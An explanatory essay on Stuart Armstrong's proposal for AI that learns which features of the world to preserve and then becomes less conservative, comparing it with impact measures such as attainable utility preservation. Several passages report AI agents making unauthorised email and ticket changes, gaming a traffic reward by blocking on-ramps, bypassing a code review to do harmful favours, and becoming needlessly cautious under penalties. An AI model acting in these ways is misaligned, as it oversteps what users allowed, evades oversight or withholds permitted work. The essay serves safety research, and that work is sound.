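# Stuart Armstrong's Proposal for an AI That Learns What to Preserve, Then Relaxes

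## What problem was Armstrong trying to solve?

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI causes while doing its task but that isn't part of the task. For example, a cleaning robot might smash a vase while crossing the room. In the late 2010s, several researchers looked for a general rule that would make an AI avoid side effects without anyone having to list them. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later a co-founder of the firm Aligned AI, helped write one of the first such rules. By 2021 he thought all of these rules were missing something, and his post *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* outlines a project to supply it.

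The problem starts with how people specify tasks. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number for each thing it does. The agent learns the behaviour that earns the highest total. If the reward is only for crossing a room quickly, breaking a vase doesn't lower the total, so the agent that has learned the task best will break the vase if doing so saves a step. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then need others for the lamp, the cat and anything else the agent might harm. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, pointed out that this list also has to grow with the power of the AI. A weak AI with the goal of filtering spam will sort messages, but a strong enough one could also achieve that goal by shutting down the internet.

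Something similar happens on a much smaller scale in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket-handling tasks, each with an explicit record of the changes the user has authorised. Eleven language models attempted every task once, and a program checked each change they made against that record. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made an unauthorised change. For example, a user might ask for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the model sends it but also comments on a linked internal ticket. Among runs scored as reaching the user's goal, the share was 12.8%, but that figure includes 45 ambiguous tasks in which the model should ask before acting and the scoring counts the goal as met whatever it does. Without those tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs still contain an unauthorised change. The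 rate ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% of runs across the models, all of which are older than the best models of late 2026.

When the researchers told three of the models to confirm before acting, unauthorised changes fell by 52 to 71%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of agents built on language models at the evaluation stage. The work Armstrong was responding to tried to make avoiding side effects part of the agent's objective.

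### Charging the agent for change

An impact measure is a formula that penalises an AI for changing the world, or its own abilities, too much. To build one, a designer starts from the task reward and picks a baseline, meaning the state of the world with which to compare the actual one. The designer then needs some way of measuring the distance between the two, and a weight that says how much distance matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward for a step as

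r(s, a) − β · d(x; b)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, x is the state that results, b is the baseline state, d is the distance between them and β is the weight. Walking around a vase takes only an extra second or two, so even a modest penalty for breaking it is enough to make the agent go around. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the agent breaks them because the task reward outweighs the penalty. The formula has no separate terms for eggs and vases, so it relies on β to make the penalty large enough to protect the vase but small enough to allow the omelette.

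Armstrong and Levinstein's version has the same form, U = u − μR, where u is for the task, R is the impact and μ is its weight. They capped u so that an enormous success at the task could not outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact. Their baseline is the world in which the AI was never switched on. To measure distance from that baseline, they proposed describing the world through millions or billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Any complete set of readings has one probability with the AI on and another with it off, and R is the largest difference between the two across all such sets. They hoped that no AI could gain much power without disturbing some of these readings. Unlike the features in Armstrong's later proposal, these do not have to be things anyone cares about.

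They acknowledged two difficulties with setting μ. The obvious method is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it slowly, but after a million harmless steps, the next might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous range. There may also be no useful range, because people will notice and discuss anything the AI visibly does, which is itself an impact. A later review, *Low impact agency* (2023), still listed defining low impact as an unsolved problem.

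The next measures compared what the agent could still do. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, which measures how much harder each possible state of the environment is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline state, and averages these losses. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact, so it is penalized for all of those states.

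Attainable utility preservation, which *Conservative Agency* (2019) introduced, replaces states with goals. In the form that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, the agent's reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is again the task reward. The designer also supplies n auxiliary reward functions, which are goals the agent does not have to pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, so each term in the sum is the difference that action a makes to the agent's ability to achieve goal i. Dividing the sum by n gives the average difference, and λ sets how much that average matters.

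Suppose the only auxiliary goal is putting flowers in the vase, with a value of 10 if the agent stands still and 0 if it breaks the vase. With λ at 0.5, the penalty for breaking the vase is 5, so if the shortcut saves only 1, the agent walks around. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so an action that greatly increases the agent's abilities is penalized as much as one that reduces them by the same amount. This discourages the agent from grabbing resources as well.

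Oddly, the method's auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues tested this in SafeLife, a game on a large grid where coloured cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. Depending on the task, the agent earned reward for growing grey cells in marked places or for destroying red ones. The reward ignored green cells, and the side-effect score measured how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. In the basic schedule, the agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number, which had no particular meaning, became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that goal, then 3.9 million on the task itself with the penalty applied.

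The researchers compared the penalised agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. On the easiest growing task, the penalised agent caused 28% of the other agent's side effects and earned more reward. Where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward. It did less well on the other two tasks. With more green cells on the grid, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward, and in the red-cell task it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. An agent with a cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting grid, protected the green cells better in those two tasks but earned less reward. In the task with random cells, it usually earned none. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would perform on unfamiliar levels.

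This was a notable result for 2020 because earlier tests had used grids with a few dozen states, while SafeLife has billions. The weight λ was still hard to set. When the researchers raised it far enough, the agent stopped moving. Overman and Bayati (2026), who build on the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that the original offers no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety.

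### The sushi and the vase

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, designed two small worlds to show how much the choice of baseline matters, and Armstrong uses both in his post.

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a goal square, and can do so in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt on the way. It should leave the sushi alone. In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will smash at the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. It should do that and then stay put.

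An agent without any impact penalty does fairly well in both worlds, scoring 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. The two worlds test whether the penalty makes the agent behave worse.

If the baseline is the starting state, it includes the uneaten sushi on the belt. Once the person eats the sushi, every state that contains it becomes permanently unreachable, and the agent is penalized for a loss it didn't cause. Knocking the dish off the belt takes no extra steps and keeps the sushi in existence, so the agent does this, and the person loses their dinner.

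The natural fix is to compare the world with a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent receives no penalty for allowing it and doesn't interfere. But the vase smashes in the baseline. After the agent lifts the vase off the belt and collects its reward, it receives a penalty at every later step because the vase is still intact. It has no more reward to earn, so it minimizes the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Undoing a wanted result to return the world to the baseline is called offsetting.

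A third choice, the stepwise baseline, is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Attainable utility preservation makes this kind of comparison, which is why ∅ appears in its formula. Krakovna and colleagues used relative reachability as the distance, counting states as less reachable the longer they take to reach, and found the following:

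| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Takes the sushi away | Saves the vase |
| Doing nothing since the start | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back |
| Doing nothing for the latest step | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

Krakovna initially saw this as a win for the stepwise baseline, but *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020) describes a case where that baseline fails. An agent opens the front door to go to the store. One step later, the open door is the default, so the agent has no reason to close it and may even be penalized for doing so. In this case, people do want the agent to undo what it did. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, whereas an intact vase was the goal of the rescue, and none of the three baselines includes that distinction.

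Krakovna suggested putting the distinction into the task reward. If the agent is rewarded for every moment the vase is intact, and not just once for the rescue, it has no motive to break the vase afterwards, and the designer can go back to comparing the agent with one that never acted. This works for a vase, but it is harder to see how it works for a cure for cancer, an example that the interviewer Daniel Filan put to her on the podcast AXRP in May 2021. The benefits of a cure lie in all the things people go on to do because they are alive, and a designer would have to write those into the reward. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and said it might require some information about human preferences.

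### A formula and its meaning

Armstrong thinks the two worlds are easy to judge for anyone who knows what sushi and vases are. It is good when people eat the sushi they ordered, and bad when a vase smashes for no reason. He had also found that penalties on an agent's own abilities can fail when it can build other agents, but in his 2021 post he says the more fundamental problem is that the existing measures are too "syntactic". Each is a mathematical way of telling the agent not to stray far from a baseline, whatever the baseline contains. He wanted a more "semantic" approach that would work out which side effects are desirable and to what extent. The extent matters because an agent in the real world cannot avoid all side effects and will have to trade some against others.

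The best argument for this comes from Armstrong's earlier *Reversible changes* (2019), which describes a robot whose fastest route runs through a shallow pool. On its way, the robot will kick in a bucket of water standing at the edge, whose balance of salts differs slightly from the pool's. The physical event is the same in every case, but whether anyone can reverse it depends on what people care about. If they care only about having a bucketful of water, they can dip the bucket back in. If someone balanced the salts for an industrial process, reversing the change takes a lot of work. If the water came from the last bath somebody's husband took before he died, nothing can bring it back.

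Armstrong argues that nearly every action is irreversible according to some possible preference, so a robot cautious enough to avoid all such actions would never do anything. Sometimes the robot should kick the bucket rather than go around it, because nobody minds about the water and the route matters. Only human preferences distinguish this case from those where it should go around.

Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, objected in the comments that this misses the method's purpose, which is to stop an agent from taking away people's power over their future. Turner argued that that purpose does not require the agent to know what the water means to anyone. The defence seems fair but limited. In a 2020 discussion, Turner granted that an agent would need semantic structure to tell cats from pigeons, or to account for breakages too far away to affect its own options,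 such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet.

Krakovna's position changed little because it was already fairly close to Armstrong's. In a comment on the 2019 post, she stated his point more sharply than he had, writing that a measure with no information about human values has to give the same penalty for a precious bucket as for a worthless one. Armstrong called her comment "an excellent summary". She disputed some of his examples, however. When he wrote in 2020 that an agent needs semantic structure to see that a dead pedestrian is bad and a startled pigeon is fine, she replied that killing the pedestrian eliminates more options, so a measure of options already ranks the two correctly. But she added later in the thread that impact measures were unlikely to work without any such structure.

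In the AXRP interview she said that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of values. She was not sure how much she liked the bucket example, but she accepted the conclusion and did not think it ruled out the approach. Preferences can enter through the description of the world, if it records what people care about and leaves out the positions of molecules, or through extra weight on the options people value most. She tentatively suggested that even if the AI has to learn human preferences anyway, a separate term for low impact would be useful because it would make the reward function easier for people to interpret.

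Armstrong thought that part of human values should be enough for the AI, because people who disagree about nearly everything can still agree on what counts as a small change. He and Krakovna agreed on this in 2019, but they still had to explain where an AI would get that part. In 2021, Armstrong suggested looking at what usually happens. For example, people tend to eat the sushi they order, and they rarely put a precious vase on a dangerous conveyor belt.

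## What would the AI learn to preserve, and how?

In one of the six project outlines in his series *AI Safety Subprojects*, Armstrong proposes building many small simulated worlds modelled on the sushi and vase worlds, each containing a harmful side effect that an AI could cause. Every world would exist in several copies. The AI would act in some, simulated "humans" in others, and other artificial agents in the rest. He suggests that all of these could be placed in one large shared world, like the online game Second Life.

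The programmers write the features in advance, so the AI doesn't have to discover them. A feature is a describable property of a situation, such as "the vase is intact" or "someone has eaten the sushi". The AI learns the feature distribution, meaning how often each feature or combination of features occurs, and how features change over time. The researchers then give it an ordinary job, such as cleaning or moving goods, and it tries to do the job while keeping the other features within their usual range.

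All of this depends on what *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* calls a "key fact", that the world is already going in an "adequate" way without the AI's interference. If the "humans" were mostly miserable, the AI would learn to keep them that way, but they eat their sushi, smash few vases and have an acceptable time.

The project has four aims, in order. The first is for the AI to work out a general way of avoiding harmful side effects from the typical features of its environments. The second is for the researchers to note what works and what fails in interesting ways. Armstrong expects the result to be far too conservative, so the third is to make the AI less cautious without losing much of its good behaviour. The fourth is to use the lessons to design new projects with less clearly defined features, for example with data from real people.

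Armstrong's post presents a plan that he wanted to improve before anyone implemented it. He ran no experiment for the post, and it leaves out the formula, which comes from his earlier and much longer post on model splintering. That is his name for what happens when concepts that were clear in one model of the world become ambiguous in a new one.

### Scoring how normal an outcome is

A reward that an AI learns from examples can only depend on things that differ between the examples. Armstrong imagines an AI that is trained to tell happy humans from sad ones and ends up replacing the humans with humanoid robots. Everyone in the training data was human, whether happy or sad, so being human made no difference to the reward and the AI has no reason to keep people human.

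His remedy is to reward the AI for keeping the world similar to the training data. He describes a model of the world as M = {F, E, Q}, where F is a set of features, E is the set of environments the model covers (each a combination of feature values), and Q is a probability distribution over those environments. In a simple model of a gas, for example, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, the environments are everyday conditions, and Q comes from the gas laws, so any three features determine the fourth. In a model of a sushi restaurant, Q would assign a high probability to people eating what they order.

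The typicality of an environment e is then

R_M(e) = log Q(e)

With natural logarithms, an outcome that is certain scores 0, one with a 95% chance scores −0.05, one with a 5% chance scores −3.0, and one with a 0.1% chance scores −6.9. If two unrelated features both take unusual values, their penalties add up.

Armstrong had criticised impact measures for being too "syntactic", but his own proposal is also a formula. In his notes on the formalism, he concedes that the features on their own are pure syntax, since a temperature and a frequency of light are both written as positive numbers. But Q relates the features to one another, and he thinks that enough of these relations do much to determine what each feature means. That seems right for telling sushi from vases, since the two are involved in very different patterns of events. It is less convincing for learning what people care about, because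 the relations describe what happens to the sushi but not whether anyone is pleased about it.

### One rule for the sushi and the vase

The simplest way to use the typicality score is to add it to the task reward R:

total = R + α log Q

Here α is a positive number that sets how much typicality matters. The following numbers are invented for illustration, not Armstrong's. They make both worlds a little harder than Krakovna's originals, because the AI has to give up some task reward to make the right choice.

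Suppose people eat the sushi in 95% of episodes and lose it in the other 5%. The direct route knocks it off the belt and earns 1.0, while a detour earns 0.9. The detour costs 0.1 in task reward and gains α × (log 0.95 − log 0.05), or about 2.94α, so it wins once α is above about 0.034. Now suppose vases survive in 98% of episodes, and taking one off the belt costs the AI 0.1 in task reward. The gain in typicality is about 3.89α, so the rescue wins once α is above about 0.026. With α at 0.05, the AI does the right thing in both worlds:

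| Choice | Task reward | log Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight and knock the sushi off | 1.0 | −3.00 | 0.85 |
| Take the detour | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Leave the vase to smash | 1.0 | −3.91 | 0.80 |
| Take the vase off the belt | 0.9 | −0.02 | 0.90 |

The AI also has no motive for offsetting, because putting the vase back would bring back the low score for a smashed vase. The AI compares the outcome with what is usual, not with what would have happened without the AI.

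What the AI learns to preserve depends on which situations it counts. Vases in general rarely smash, but vases nearing the end of a conveyor belt probably do. Suppose nine out of ten of those smash. If the AI uses that narrower frequency, it will treat a smashed vase as the normal outcome and leave the vase on the belt. Worse, if the task rewards it once for taking the vase off, it will then gain 2.2α by putting it back, which is offsetting again. But the AI can't simply use the broadest frequency everywhere, because the sushi example needs a fairly narrow one (sushi that somebody has ordered, not all fish). The 2021 post gives no rule for choosing between frequencies. The copies with "human" agents might help, since if those agents usually rescue vases from belts, even the narrow frequency favours a rescue.

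### The formula Armstrong printed

Armstrong's own combination multiplies the two scores:

(max R − R) · log Q

R is the reward learned in training and max R is its highest value there. The bracket measures how far the AI falls short of a perfect result, so a perfect result makes the whole product zero, however odd the outcome. Zero is also the best possible score, because the bracket is otherwise positive and log Q is never above zero. In the sushi example, knocking the dish off scores 0 × −3.00 = 0 and the detour scores 0.1 × −0.05 = −0.005, so the AI knocks the dish off. It would still take the direct route if that led to a one-in-a-billion outcome. The formula also doesn't penalise replacing people with robots, the case it was meant to handle, if the robots can look as happy as the happiest person in the training data.

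If the AI later found a way to earn more than max R, the bracket would turn negative and the AI would score higher for stranger outcomes. Armstrong mentions a second option, R plus α times the typicality-adjusted reward, but as printed the added term is the same product, so it also vanishes when R is at its maximum. Adding α log Q directly avoids the problem and may be what he had in mind.

None of this weakens the idea much. Armstrong presents his formula as one of many possible definitions and suggests improvements himself, such as grouping similar worlds and setting a lower bound on the logarithm so that a completely new outcome doesn't score minus infinity.

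Something close to the additive version has also worked in experiments. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied AIs that earn a high reward while failing at what the designer wanted. In a traffic simulator, for example, the AI controlled a few cars among human drivers and earned reward for high average speed. It learned to block the on-ramps, so that cars on the highway moved freely while the cars behind it waited indefinitely. Ordinary drivers hardly ever do this, so the researchers subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew as the AI's states and actions became less like those of a base policy, a reasonable existing way of doing the task.

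The penalty stopped the trick. On total commute time (in thousands, higher is better), the AI scored −57.4 without the penalty and −1.15 with it. The base policy scored −2.3, and an AI trained directly on commute time scored −0.93. In a simulator of diabetes patients, where the written reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin, the same kind of penalty raised the score from −599 to −47.6, while the base policy scored −72.6. In a pandemic simulator, the penalised AI only just beat the base policy.

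Laidlaw and colleagues also compared penalties on unusual situations with penalties on unusual actions. The two are equivalent in chatbot training, and penalties on situations did better in the other tests. In the diabetes simulator, for example, an AI can give doses that each look nearly normal and still push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. This supports Armstrong's choice to score features of the world, but the comparison with his plan is imperfect. Their AI stayed close to a policy that already did the same task tolerably well, whereas Armstrong's would learn from ordinary life and then do a task that may be new. The figures are also for the penalty weight that did best in each simulator, which a designer who can't measure the real goal would have trouble finding.

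### The likeliest outcome can be a strange one

The logarithm has a less obvious problem when there are many features. If a restaurant has 100 diners, each with an independent 95% chance of eating their sushi, about five dishes go uneaten on a normal day. Yet the single most probable outcome is that all 100 people eat. Any particular set of five abstainers is about 2.5 million times less likely, but there are many such sets. An AI that maximises log Q would therefore have a reason to get the last five people to eat, even though everyone eats on only 0.6% of days.

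Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar data know this problem well. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes a simple probability model of images in which the likeliest image is plain grey, although the model's samples never look like it. *SCOPED* (2025) makes the same point and treats data as normal when its log-probability is close to the average for the distribution, not when it is as high as possible.

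Armstrong's AI could use that test too, and would then leave the five abstainers alone. But on a day when all 100 people wanted their sushi, it would have a reason to spoil about five dishes, because that would bring the restaurant back to normal.

### Usual and valued

The spoiled dishes illustrate the main objection to the plan, which is that what usually happens isn't always what people want. Some harms are common. If 70% of the flats in the training data are damp, an AI that dries one out by repairing its roof loses about 0.85α for making that flat unusual. Good things can also be rare, such as the first cure for a disease.

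Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people do, from injunctive norms, which are what people approve of. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) gives the example of an online meeting where everyone has their camera on. That is the descriptive norm, but you can't tell from that whether anyone would mind if you turned yours off. An AI that learns from how often things happen learns the descriptive norm.

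Armstrong could reply in two ways. First, the proposal assumes that the world is adequate. In a simulation, the designers can make this true by building worlds without common harms, so an AI that keeps things as they are does no great damage. The designers have to use their own values to decide what is adequate, but that is much less work than writing down everything people want. Second, the AI later learns what it may change, which is supposed to allow rare goods like the cure.

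These replies work best if the AI uses typicality only to decide what to leave alone while it pursues its task. In the vase example, however, the AI acts to make the world more normal. It would have the same motive to interfere with the diner who orders sushi and then decides not to eat it, or with someone who sells their house to live on a boat. A designer could count only the unusual things that the AI itself causes, but then the AI wouldn't rescue the vase unless somebody rewarded it for doing so.

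Programmers could also give the AI better evidence than frequencies. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative, and predicts that newcomers learn norms by watching those sanctions. On that view, the AI should consider whether anyone objects when a vase breaks, as well as how often vases break. The "human" agents in Armstrong's worlds could supply this evidence if the programmers made them complain.

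*NormGym* (2026) resembles Armstrong's setup. It puts a newcomer AI into simulated communities with unwritten rules, which the AI has to learn by interacting with the members. The 50 rules cover where agents may go, how and when they may act, how they should behave around others and who gets a shared resource. *NormGym* uses rules peculiar to these communities so that a language model is less able to rely on customs it already knows. This is a sensible change from 2021, since today's language models have little need for thousands of simulated restaurants to learn that people eat the sushi they order.

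A language model's answer about what is normal may mix the usual with the ideal, so asking one may not be a good substitute for counting. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024), researchers asked a model for the average amount of something, such as daily hours of television, then for the ideal amount, and then for a sample. In 24 of 36 categories the sample fell on the ideal side of the average, compared with about 18 expected by chance. This lean towards the ideal could even be useful for Armstrong's purposes if the model's ideals are good.

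### Who chooses the features?

In the 2021 plan, the programmers choose the features used to describe the world, and the AI doesn't protect anything they leave out. Adding detail can also cause trouble. If they add a feature for the second at which the diner takes the last bite, and all 100 possible seconds are equally likely, each exact way of eating the sushi has a probability of 0.95%. Losing the sushi is still a single outcome, with a probability of 5%, so it becomes the more typical one and the AI knocks the sushi off the belt. Grouping similar worlds together would fix this, but someone has to decide that the sushi matters and the time of the last bite doesn't.

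Armstrong and Levinstein had tried to make the choice of features matter less by using an enormous number of them. Even they had to leave some out, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, which changes when someone switches the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues objected in 2018 to defining side effects through a prepared list of features, because writing the list takes a lot of human input and is unlikely to scale to complex environments. *Low impact agency* suggests that choosing features may be unavoidable, because a useful measure of impact has to ignore countless atomic-level changes that nobody cares about.

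A good list of features already contains a fair amount of information about human values. In Armstrong's simulation, the AI starts with that information and only has to learn how the listed features normally behave. His fourth aim is to move to data from real people, and the AI would then no longer have the list.

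## How would the AI learn to be less conservative?

Armstrong expected the AI to be too cautious. His example in *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* is an AI surgeon, taken from one of his earlier posts, that might hurt its patients to keep their pain at the usual level.

The surgeon appears in *If I were a well-intentioned AI* (2020), a series in which Armstrong takes the part of an AI that means well but doesn't know exactly what people want. The third post is about extremal Goodhart, where a measure that tracks a goal in ordinary situations stops tracking it at extreme values. In its example, the AI has to cure cancer. It has seen human surgeons cut out tumours, with each operation scored roughly by how many cancer cells were left. It can cut with a scalpel as the surgeons did, use a laser, which works better, or dissolve the patient in acid, which works best if only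 cancer cells count.

If the AI imitates the surgeons, it will use the scalpel and do about as well as the best of them. The laser and the acid both score higher, and neither resembles anything in the examples, so the score gives no reason to prefer the laser. Armstrong therefore has the AI look at what happened to the patients later. Those with high-scoring operations tended to survive, live for years, thank the surgeon, pay more tax, complain about pain and be more prone to dementia. They paid more tax and were more prone to dementia because they lived longer. They complained more about pain because patients whose operations had failed complained about other things instead.

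An AI that raises the score while preserving all of these features will choose the laser, because dissolving patients would stop them from paying tax. But it will also make sure the operation hurts, keep the risk of dementia from falling, and prod its patients to thank it and fill out their tax returns.

### Why a smaller penalty doesn't help

The obvious remedy is to make the AI care less about what is usual. Suppose it maximises its surgery score plus α log Q, where log Q is the typicality score and α its weight. With some invented values for the three operations, the totals are:

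| Operation | Surgery score | Q | Total at α = 0.001 | Total at α = 0.02 | Total at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalpel | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Laser | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Acid | 1.00 | one in a billion | 0.98 | 0.59 | −1.07 |

The AI chooses the acid when α is below about 0.003, the laser when α is between about 0.003 and 0.038, and the scalpel above that. The middle range is usable, but finding it in advance is as hard as finding the right weight for an impact measure. It also exists only because Q describes what happens to the patient. If the features included the surgeon's tool, a laser operation might be as unheard of as an acid bath, and if both had the same Q, the AI would prefer the acid to the laser at every α.

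Changing the weight α doesn't solve the pain problem. If 90% of patients normally complain of pain, the AI gains α × (log 0.9 − log 0.1), or about 2.2α, by causing it. The surgery score counts only cancer cells, so as long as hurting the patient doesn't lower that score, the AI prefers to do it at any α above zero. At zero it has no reason to cause pain, but it goes back to using acid. Someone has to remove pain from the preserved features while keeping survival among them.

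### Releasing one feature at a time

Armstrong suggests several ways to make the AI less conservative. One is to give it more examples, both good and bad. If the training data include humans marked as good and humanoid robots marked as bad, the AI can learn the difference as part of its reward and needs the typicality score less. People could also describe operations that nobody has yet performed. Armstrong's example is an operation that leaves the patient with no cancer and no pain, allows a quick discharge from hospital and costs little. From this the AI could learn that it doesn't have to preserve the pain.

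An example only helps with differences that somebody thought to include. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article from a website about AI alignment, illustrates this with an AI that has to make a safe burrito. If its designers label a burrito containing botulinum toxin as bad, the AI might use ricin instead, and if they add ricin to the examples, it might use radioactive iodine. This is a good argument for starting with an AI that is too cautious and then granting it permissions, as Armstrong proposes. Forgetting a permission leaves some patients in needless pain, which is less harmful than the deaths that forgetting a prohibition can cause.

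The designer can also explicitly permit a feature to leave its usual range. The date needs this permission, since otherwise the AI would lose points for doing anything after its training period. Another option is decorrelation, which allows two features that always occurred together in training to occur separately. Armstrong's example is a medical AI that has learned from healthy people, in whom digestion and brain activity normally go together. He would use labelled examples to point out a cluster of features related to each, let the two clusters vary separately and have the AI concentrate on the brain.

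He doesn't give a formula for this, but the simplest version would replace the frequency of the combination with the product of the two separate frequencies. Suppose brain and digestion both work in 98% of cases and both fail in 1.98%, and each works without the other in 0.01%. A patient with an active brain who has to be fed through a drip then has a log Q of −9.2. A patient in whom both have failed has a log Q of −3.9, so the AI would have a reason to let the first patient's brain fail as well. After decorrelation, the patient on the drip scores −3.9 and the other scores −7.8.

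Decorrelation wouldn't be enough for the surgeon, because a painless recovery is rare in its own right and would still carry a penalty of 2.2α. The AI must also be allowed to move pain outside its usual range, preferably only downwards, since allowing both directions would remove the penalty for agony too. Armstrong warns that each new freedom adds new ways for things to go wrong.

The AI could also ask people which features matter to them. This is hard because the features an AI finds may not correspond to anything people have words for, and people often misjudge what they want. If people say that pain is bad, Armstrong therefore wants the AI to reduce it only until other features that normally go with being free of pain start to disappear, rather than minimise it at any cost. People who aren't in pain usually have other good things in their lives, and a patient drugged into permanent bliss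 would lose them, so the AI should stop well before that. This only works if the AI is still preserving enough other features, because each one it releases leaves it with one less sign that it has gone too far.

Finally, the AI could begin with small changes and make larger ones as people respond to them. Armstrong wants it to favour situations where people can easily say what they think of the latest change and of changes they imagine coming next. He also wants it to be more cautious than people ask it to be, since they underestimate uncertainty even when they try not to. The AI may drift towards describing its plans seductively, without intending to mislead anyone, because people choose the plans that sound best. It should therefore treat their answers as noisy and biased, even when it believes it has already removed both problems.

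### The yellow taxi

In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI learns to drive people to the airport from recordings of human drivers, perhaps ranked by speed. In every recording, the passengers arrived alive with their luggage, and the taxi was yellow. Armstrong points out that nothing in the data gives the AI a reason to value the passengers' survival more than the taxi's colour.

The typicality score has the same problem. After 1,000 such trips, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1 in 1,002 for both a dead passenger and a blue car. The AI's penalty for either is therefore about 6.9α, so the AI would choose a yellow car with a 50% chance of killing the passenger over an equally fast, perfectly safe blue one.

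The designer can easily teach the AI that survival matters more than paint color by adding recordings of blue taxis and some simulated crashes marked as failures, because both differences are obvious to a person. Armstrong himself suggests letting speed go beyond its usual range while the AI still avoids accidents and speeding tickets. This lets the AI drive faster than the people it learned from, but doesn't by itself make survival matter more than paint, so he also wants to check that the AI gives survival priority.

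The AI could settle the question of colour by asking a passenger. But it can only ask about features it has, and Armstrong notes that it may have none for survival, since it has never needed to tell living passengers from dead ones. In the 2021 project, the programmers would supply that feature. The wording of a question also affects the answer. Most people would accept an offer to get them to the airport ten minutes earlier, but fewer would if the AI mentioned the extra risk of a crash.

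Changing behavior in small steps works well for harms that people notice at once, such as pain, but it is least useful for rare disasters, which it can easily miss. Suppose the AI drives a little faster and the chance of a fatal crash rises to 1 in 10,000 trips. After 1,000 trips at the new speed, there is about a 90% chance that nobody has died, so the AI will probably have heard only that passengers like arriving early.

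### Penalties and explanations

There is some recent evidence on how feedback compares with a penalty. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna work as software engineers on separate tasks. One needed a change to a file that only the other could edit. The change was supposed to go through a reviewer, who was unavailable, but the other copy could make it anyway as a favour. In this experiment, the obvious change would always break an absent team's software, but a safe alternative always existed.

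With no countermeasure, the owner did the favour in 77.5% of 200 tasks, and 43.9% of those favours broke something. The researchers then told the agents that they would lose points whenever the absent team's tests failed, and showed them a running record of the losses. The share of favours that broke something fell to 24.1%, but the owner helped in only 70.5% of tasks. Another version replaced the penalty with a report after each task that identified the exact edit that had caused any damage. The share of harmful favours fell to 20.7%, and the owner helped in 87% of tasks.

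These percentages make the explanations look better at preventing harm than they were. The number of harmful favours was 68 with no countermeasure, 34 with the penalty and 36 with the explanations. The penalty and the explanations differed more in the number of safe favours, which rose from 87 to 107 with the penalty and to 138 with the explanations. Some of the caution under the penalty was unnecessary. In one task, an owner had safely extended how long a service kept its logs, but with the penalty the owner approved the same change and didn't make it.

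This fits Armstrong's view that an AI needs to know which changes matter, and that general pressure to be careful is a poor substitute. But the test was small and used only one model. The penalised agents also received some feedback through the record of their losses, and helping more had a drawback, because every favour bypassed the review. The agents could also learn from damage because the researchers reset the software after each task, which a surgeon can't do with a patient.

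### How other designs set their caution

Other researchers have proposed conservative agents, and most of their designs also have a number somebody must choose. A quantilizer, for example, ranks the available plans by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. Suppose the plans come from human surgeons, who choose the laser in 1% of operations and acid in one out of a billion. With q at 10%, the quantilizer uses the laser in one operation out of ten and acid in one out of a hundred million. With q at 1% it nearly always uses the laser, and with q at a billionth it always uses acid.

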